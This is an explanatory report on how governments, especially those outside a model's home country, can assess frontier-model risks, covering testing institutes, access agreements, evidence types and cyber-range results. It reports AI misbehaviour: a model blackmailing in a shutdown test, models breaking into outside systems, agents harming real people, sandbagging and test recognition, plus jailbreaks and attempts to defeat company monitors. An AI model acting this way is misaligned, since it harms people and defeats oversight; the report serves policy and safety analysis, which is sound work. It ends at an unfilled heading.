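# Can governments that do not share AI risk information still assess frontier-model risks?

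## What governments need to know about frontier models, and who holds the information

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. In autumn 2026, governments were trying to examine frontier models that included Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Governments want to know how much damage such models could do, either because a criminal uses them or because they act in ways nobody intended. To judge this, a government needs models to test, documents from the developer (the company that trains the model) and reports of what has gone wrong. A few companies in the United States and China hold most of this.

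Definitions of a frontier model differ. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference in China, define frontier models by capability and set no threshold for computing power. A small model that matched the capabilities of a much larger one could be a frontier model under their definition but not under California's.

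Cyberattacks are among the risks that worry governments most. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers and defenders alike. One organisation told ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, that its count of officially catalogued flaws rose from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day when it used frontier AI tools. These figures come from a single unnamed source, but they give a sense of the pace.

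With biological and chemical weapons, the concern is "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. In 2025 several developers released models with heavier safeguards, such as refusals, filters and monitoring, because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That finding is weaker than it may sound, because testers cannot let a novice make a pathogen to see whether a model helps, and must rely on indirect tests. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a test in which British government testers sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe for anthrax. The test showed that the safeguards failed, but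 not whether the recipe would have worked for a beginner, which is much harder to test.

Loss of human control means that a model acts outside its instructions and its developer or user cannot readily stop it. This used to be mainly a subject of theory and laboratory demonstrations, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. Some official lists cover more risks, such as the EU's, which also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

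### Why the developer holds most of the evidence

Developers know more about their frontier models than outsiders do, mostly for practical reasons. A frontier model usually runs on computers that its developer owns or rents. Outsiders send it text and get text back through whatever filters the developer has added. The developer can switch those filters off, knows exactly which version gave an answer, and keeps logs of what customers and its own staff did with the model. It can also test the model and use it inside the company before any outsider knows that the model exists. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are a partial exception, though the developer still keeps the training records and its own test results.

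Companies control most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. The companies also employ many of the people who could interpret that data.

Publication closes only part of the gap. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a frontier model, but it lets them make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or American national security. A summary gives the conclusion without enough detail for an outsider to rerun the test. Companies also set the standards. British MPs heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers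 & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

Developers do not know everything about their own models either. The International AI Safety Report found that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A government could therefore receive all of a developer's results and still misjudge the model's risks.

### The public bodies and their powers

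The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best-known government testing body, has no legal right to test models and examines them before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and focused its work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, excluding bias and freedom of speech, according to the department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The MPs' committee wants a separate regulator that could demand independent checks and block a release, with AISI supplying technical evidence. In October 2026 ministers were still considering how serious incidents and near misses should be reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute,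 a research body in London, told ITPro that their plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called CAISI until recently. It also relies on voluntary agreements, and it is much smaller, with about $10 million for 2026 according to The Indian Express. Its mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign models for backdoors and covert influence. The mandate also includes representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. So the office that would be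 the natural channel for sharing American test results also has the job of opposing some of the regulation that foreign governments might base on them. It may still share the results, but this conflict is a reason not to assume it will.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the sole enforcer of the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* presents these powers as a second resort, for when "technical compliance dialogues" with the company fall short. Staffing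 may matter as much as legal powers. The Office has more than 125 employees, working on areas from industrial policy to health, but it began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

ENISA and the AI Office are separate EU bodies, though both now deal with frontier models. ENISA dates from 2004. It gives advice, works on security certification and supports cooperation among member states. In September 2026 it was testing Mythos 5, after months of negotiation with Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to request a model, so ENISA needs either the developer's agreement or the Commission's help.

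In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports that Senate Bill 53 requires. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovery, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. These legal duties give the state written reports, but hands-on testing still happens mainly through the federal government's voluntary agreements.

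China spreads the work over several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China is a regulator with binding powers. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose public generative AI service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms. National Technical Committee 260, which writes cybersecurity standards, issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. One part covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance do research and supply expertise. Both contributed to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report, so it is one of the few English-language sources on how people close to the Chinese system weigh these risks.

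### Home governments and outside governments

A model's home government is the government of the country where its developer is based. Every other government that has to assess the model is an outside government. A government can be either, depending on the model. The United States is the home government for Claude, GPT and Gemini, but it was an outside government when CAISSI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

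Wilkinson and colleagues describe the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else in AI development, with developing countries largely dependent on one or the other for the technology. Britain has no major developer of its own but has done about as well as an outside government can. In August 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the big Western companies, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Within weeks there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. By October testing was under way again, and Narayan was talking about the limits of relying on "someone else's technology", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models,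 minister says*.

A government does not automatically have evidence about frontier models just because their developers are based in its country. CAISI has agreements with developers but cannot compel them to provide information. California's law requires incident reports to go to the state government, so the federal government receives them only if someone passes them on. A home government does have proximity to developers and leverage over them because they operate under its laws. It can obstruct an outside government even when it knows little more itself.

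### The evidence dilemma

Any government that waits for better information faces what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in measures that do not work, while delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. For instance, a rule that requires one kind of test can be out of date by the next generation of models. But a government that waits for proof that a model can help cause a catastrophe may get that proof only when one happens.

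California's Senate Bill 53 is meant to produce better evidence for later laws. It lets developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose some of the information behind it. Ziosi and the other contributors broadly approve, but they also want the state to build up its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

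A developer's home government will often learn more about a model's risks by waiting. An outside government can wait a year and learn very little, because what it learns depends on decisions by companies and another government. The risk can also grow during that time. In July 2026, ENISA expected open-weight models to match the cyber capabilities of the leading closed models within 9 to 12 months, after which a developer's filters and account bans would no longer restrict attackers' access to those capabilities. An outside government therefore has a stronger reason than most to produce its own evidence, or to act on less of it.

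### Three kinds of information failure

Complaints that governments are "in the dark" about AI tend to run together three different problems.

The simplest reason a government may lack information about a frontier model is that the developer has not shared it. The law may not require disclosure or may cover only some events, or a voluntary agreement may have lapsed. In Britain, a committee of MPs listed the lack of statutory access to models and the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical weaknesses in the country's safeguards. Legislation can help if the government has some power over the company.

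A different problem arises when one government has the information and does not share it with another. For example, a developer in San Francisco might comply with California law by reporting to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) that a model injured people in Portugal. The state may pass the report to its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), but that list includes no foreign government, and the report is exempt from the state's public records law. Portugal's government might still learn of the injuries from the US government, the company or the victims, but a stricter reporting duty in California would not by itself change what it knows. Using public information on 24 countries, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30% had reasonably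 stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

The last problem is that governments may be unable to compare their evidence even if they share all of it. Government institutes use different tests, and Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to the lack of a common standard between the British and American bodies. Evaluators may also test different versions of the same model. When ENISA began testing Mythos 5, neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which configuration ENISA had, and a version with different safeguards can give different results.

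Some of this mismatch has a good reason. CAISSI's partner Scale AI built a test of 600 chemistry questions, on which the best models scored about 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes the company's reason for keeping the questions secret, which is that models learn tests that circulate widely. That would make the scores unreliable. But the secrecy also means that a foreign institute with its own secret chemistry test cannot easily tell whether 67% on its test is equivalent to 67% on the American one. An international network of institutes works on common methods, but these are of little use to a government that has no model to apply them to.

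The first problem calls for duties on companies, the second for agreements between states, and the third for shared methods and careful records. A lack of sharing between governments matters much less if developers inform every government directly than if they inform only their home government, because other governments then depend on it to pass the information on. The case to examine is therefore one in which the home government passes on nothing. We need to assess how much an outside government can still learn from its own tests and observations and from developers that choose or are obliged to inform it, and how far it can trust its findings without anyone else's results to compare them with.

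## Deciding what evidence a risk judgment needs

Suppose a developer tells a foreign government that its new model poses a low risk of catastrophic harm. Before the government can check this claim, it has to work out what would make it true. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that INESIA, the French government's AI evaluation institute, advises evaluators short of time or money to start from the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it.

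A model can cause a catastrophe only if it is capable of causing one. A person must also get the model to use that capability despite the developer's safeguards, or the model must use it unprompted, and everyone who might have stopped it must fail. A developer can therefore argue that the risk is low because the model is too weak, because it has no tendency to do harm and reliably refuses people who want it to, or because the company would notice trouble in time. Developers usually combine these arguments because none is certain.

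While models are weak, a risk judgment can rest mostly on evidence of their capabilities. If a model cannot break into a well-defended network even with every restriction removed, it matters little whether its filters would stop it from trying. Once it can, the case for low risk depends on the model's tendencies, its safeguards and the company's monitoring, all of which are much harder for outsiders to check than capability.

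Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how many claims a risk judgment can depend on. Anthropic supports its conclusion about misalignment, which means that a model has aims or tendencies its developer did not intend, with eight claims. They include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. Some claims are weaker. For example, Anthropic thinks its precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have severe, unnoticed misalignment in all settings.

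Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic has considered the right threats. The full report covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. These three main threats do not include criminal use of a model for cyberattacks, so a government worried about such attacks would need other documents.

### The kinds of evidence and who holds them

Capability evidence shows what a model can do when it attempts a task. A government can produce more of this than of any other kind of evidence, because it can set a task and score the result. For a closed model, though, the best test needs a version with the safeguards off, which only the developer can supply. If a model does badly at a hacking task when a government tester uses an ordinary account, the model may lack the skill, or its safeguards may be blocking it. Open-weight models avoid this problem because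 anyone with enough computing power can retrain them to stop refusing.

Propensity evidence shows what a model tends to do unprompted, including actions nobody intended. It is harder to produce than capability evidence because a single success can prove a capability, but establishing a tendency requires knowing how often something happens in ordinary use. The developer can look for this in its logs. A government can write test scenarios, but these are easy to get wrong. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts AISI's July 2025 criticism that many tests for "scheming" (a model secretly working against its users or developer) relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions.

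In the best-known example, researchers at Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept trying until they got it. They defended this as a way to find real dangers, which is reasonable, but the result doesn't show how often a model would blackmail someone in an office.

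To judge whether safeguards hold, testers need the version that customers use, so a government can learn a good deal from a paid account. OpenAI reports that in its own cyber "jailbreak" tests, which try to trick a model past its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An outside government cannot check those figures without the test set, but it can write its own tests. However, OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. A government tester who acts like a hacker for a week may therefore measure the stricter limits, while a more careful criminal would face the ordinary ones.

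Refusal rates can also mislead. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company advises testing long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

A risk judgment may also need evidence about how the developer itself uses the model. OpenAI says that it monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does in internal use, including the model's written reasoning, and that the model had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use could begin. An outside government cannot observe any of this, but it can read what the company publishes, demand documents if it has the legal power, or rely on someone who has worked inside the company.

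Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this gap matters. Apollo, a third-party evaluator, argues that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise inside the company, long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model, as on the model itself. Apollo was moving into the embedded work it recommends, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument seems right. A test of the finished model would miss both what happened before release and weaknesses in the company's procedures.

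Outside the company, a model's risk depends on who has it and what they connect it to. The developer has the usage logs, but customers, security firms and victims each know some of what happened, and a government can question those on its own territory without asking anyone abroad.

Past incidents are valuable evidence because they do not depend on how realistic a test was, but they can be hard to learn about. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked an outside organisation's machine in January, during a security exercise that was supposed to have no internet access, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. Anthropic itself had only recently discovered the attack. A government that had heard of no such incidents by the summer could not have concluded that none had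 happened.

### A capability example: AISI's hardest simulated network

In December 2026 AISI published the results of a test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, which required OpenAI's cooperation.

AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network belongs to a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the American security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Office, management and research systems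 sit in separate parts of the network, and software on the machines looks for attacks.

An earlier AISI network, The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Its designers did not know of a solution, whereas a planted weakness would have guaranteed that one existed. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without login credentials, human help or internet access.

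Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one more GPT-6 Astra run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

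This result has two important limitations. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the test provides little evidence about whether they could have got in from outside. The error probably does not explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

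The simulation also differed from a real company's network in smaller ways. AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent security updates. The network had no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

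An earlier test by the security company Irregular is relevant to the question of defenders. In September, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tasks that involve evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though it was better at finding and exploiting flaws. The newer model's advantage might therefore shrink on a monitored network. But Irregular also concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This may be compatible with AISI's results, as the targets and starting positions differed. A government with only the September report would have had less reason for concern than one that also had AISI's.

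A capability test can show that a model is able to do something under the test's conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. AISI treats its result as a minimum and says that more money, better supporting software or a human guide could improve on it. An outside government working alone can therefore show more easily that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

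AISI's result is strong evidence that these models are capable of attacking a company network. It does not measure how well the safeguards on the public versions work, but those safeguards may soon matter less as open-weight models catch up. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier, and expected open models with similar cyber abilities during 2027. The NCSC already considered the capability evidence sufficient to act on, and told organisations to review any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

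### A propensity example: METR's review of Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit evaluator, assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers ran no tests of their own and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material that the public version left out.

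Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would have missed it, Anthropic might have written a similar report about a more dangerous model, and its low-risk verdict is weaker evidence than it appears.

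Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even after reading the public report carefully, a foreign government would probably have overestimated the monitoring. Companies have good reasons to keep some monitoring details secret, since a model or an attacker could exploit them. But the government would still have a mistaken view, and testing the model would not correct it.

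In November METR published a second review, this time of the section on automated AI research, after Anthropic gave it much more non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. "Low risk" can therefore be a fair summary but omit information that a government would want.

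A risk judgment that relies on a model's limited capabilities also goes out of date quickly. METR's October judgment applied to Anthropic's models as of July, and AISI's results show how much cyber capability can change between April and December. A government applying METR's conclusion to a later model would need to know whether the main reason for that conclusion still held.

### Why access is not evidence

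By September 2026, leading AI companies had promised to let outside evaluators examine their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the results are useful. The distinction between access and evidence is important for governments, which tend to announce access agreements as if access were enough to show that a model is safe. Access produces evidence of safety only if the evaluator would probably have seen something different had the model been dangerous.

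In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that external evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so it is unclear whether a week with the public version would count.

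Even with good access, evaluators may not learn much about the world outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to systems of several agents, which have more sources of variation. Anthropic has warned that even the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can change scores.

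A government can reduce these problems by recording exactly what it tested and how. The guidance that AISI and its partner institutes completed in July 2026 covers the settings evaluators use, how they score answers, and "elicitation", meaning the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Without a record of elicitation, nobody can tell whether a model scored poorly because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators didn't do enough to draw it out.

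Access still matters. METR learned something significant about Anthropic's monitoring from one internal document, without testing a model. An outside government with limited bargaining power may learn more from the right document than from another month of testing.

### Models that recognise tests

The International AI Safety Report found that some models can recognise tests, an ability evaluators call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in every test and act differently afterwards.

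*Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a model might deliberately underperform in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. This could lead the developer to release it with too few safeguards. A model might also behave well in a propensity test, which could lead people to trust it to act on its own when they should not.

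Evaluation awareness does not affect all evidence equally. It barely weakens AISI's result, because a model that lacks the ability to take over a network cannot fake doing so. Failures and good behaviour are less reliable evidence, and a claim of low risk depends heavily on both. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

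A model can also cause harm by mistaking a real situation for a test. When Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's machine in January, it mostly reasoned as if the machine were part of the exercise. When Anthropic later questioned it about the event, it never identified the target as a likely outsider. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that models always behave better when they think they are being tested.

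More realistic tests would help, but they can put real people at risk. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In August 2026 it reported that agents had used that access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls. Zero Energy ran without internet access, which is safer but gives a model one more clue that it is in a test.

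Apollo's preferred remedy is to give external evaluators deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. An outside government can examine an open-weight model this way on its own, but it needs the developer's permission to examine a closed one. It also needs the developer's permission to see much of the other evidence behind a low-risk claim.

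| Evidence | Main holders | What an outside government can get alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Developer; institutes and evaluators that have tested it | Tests of open-weight models and of public versions of closed models | Closed models with safeguards off; access before release |
| What it tends to do | Developer | Its own test scenarios, which evaluation awareness may distort | Logs of real use; white-box access to closed models; unredacted risk reports |
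| Whether safeguards hold | Developer | Attempts to get past the safeguards from ordinary accounts | The developer's test sets; details of account monitoring |
| Use inside the company | Developer | Published reports only | Internal documents; findings of evaluators who work inside the company |
| Use outside the company | Developer; customers | Information from domestic companies and public agencies | Usage logs; details of customers with special access |
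| What has already gone wrong | Developer; victims; sometimes the home government | Reports from domestic victims; public disclosures | Reports of incidents abroad and of near misses inside the company |

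## Getting a model to test before release

A government with access to a frontier model may still be unable to answer the questions that matter to it, because what its testers can conclude depends heavily on the type of access. They may have a customer's account, a version with the safeguards off, or a copy of the model itself.

### Levels of access

A tester with an ordinary account, with the developer's filters in place, can check whether a model's safeguards hold but learns less about its capability. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) described an automated attack that generates "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many requests. Usage limits can make capability even harder to judge. AISI found that agents' measured capability changes when testers raise the cap on computing power, so a tester with a small quota may underrate a model.

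With the safeguards off, a tester can see how far the model gets when it tries to attack a network or plan the production of a pathogen. For a closed model, the developer can switch off the filters, which are separate programs. Refusals come from training, so the developer may also have to supply a version trained to refuse less.

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, but customers may see only a summary. A tester who can read the full reasoning can better judge whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it decided not to try. The reasoning may also show that the model suspected it was being tested. The reasoning is incomplete, though, because unwritten factors can also affect what the model does.

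Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples that the tester chooses. It can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and it shows how easily someone else could undo a safeguard. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight biological models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it. A developer can let testers fine-tune the model on its own computers without handing the model over.

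Internal documents contain information about the company that tests of the model cannot reveal, such as which staff use the model and who reads the monitoring alerts. Some developers also let outsiders test their procedures directly. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from trying to defeat the monitors that frontier AI companies use internally.

A government that held the model's weights, its trained parameters, could study how the model works internally and repeat a test a year later on the same version. It could also keep its test questions secret, whereas a tester using the developer's computers may reveal which weapons or network weaknesses the government is worried about. But a thief who copied the weights could run the model indefinitely without the company's filters, so developers have good reason to guard them.

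Deeper access does not replace the simpler kinds. A government with the model's weights would still need a customer account to test the company's filters, and it would need documents to learn how staff use the model.

Testers also need access to the version that will be released. In May 2026 AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The version it had tested earlier succeeded in 3 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Early access leaves time to fix problems, but the model may become more capable before release.

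### Testing by agreement

By early 2024, AISI had begun testing models before release, and it has always relied on the developers' consent to do so. In return, AISI shares the problems it finds, and the company tries to fix them and reports back, as an AISI computer scientist explains in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. By May 2026, AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

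AISI has also signed partnerships with companies, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. These help it keep in touch with developers, but companies can also get outside testing elsewhere. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts it works with to test its models. Companies therefore have little reason to keep sharing their models with a government institute unless it offers expertise they value.

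The American arrangements began similarly. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. The US institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

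Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The centre had by then carried out dozens of evaluations, some on unreleased models, Techzine's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI allow the government to test AI models* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic remained partners under updated terms, a spokesperson told Axios for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

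For a while, the British and American institutes tested models together. In April 2024 they agreed to run joint tests and share access to models, and they published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. A home government and an outside government can therefore test the same unreleased model without one waiting for the other.

### The American framework of 2026

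President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Mythos Preview had raised alarm about AI-assisted hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can give the federal government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

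The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, using a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology might therefore fall outside the framework. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but the order has no provision for sharing them with foreign governments. It also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

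Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. Anthropic had launched the models only days earlier, Mythos 5 for selected users and Fable 5, a version with guardrails, for everyone (Poireault, 2026, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*). According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the apparent trigger was a report from Amazon of a jailbreak. The article called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

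The legal basis was also uncertain. Under the "deemed export" theory, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as exporting it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, this theory may not fit a model's answers, because they do not exist until someone asks for them.

The US government did not obviously gain from the episode either. Hashim writes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the NSA, whose analysts had been testing Mythos, reportedly lost access to the model during the dispute.

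Both models were back by 1 July. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic had added a filter to Fable 5 that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. The new filter on the public model did not help foreign institutions that wanted to test Mythos, and their access remained uncertain.

The administration took a different approach with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, asking the company in late June to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. The government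 cleared a broad launch in July.

The White House completed the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The review applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

Critics dispute that participation is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could treat a White House request as optional. The centre is a think tank strongly critical of the administration, but OpenAI's response to the GPT-5.6 request fits its argument. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government now has to approve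 the companies' lists of early-access partners, while the White House said that participation was voluntary.

Because of this secrecy, an outside government cannot look up which models the framework covers or whether a foreign testing institute can be a "trusted partner". If a developer says it cannot share a model yet, the outside government has no published rule to check the explanation against. Even some US senators have had to write to the administration for basic information.

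### Who received the Mythos models, and when

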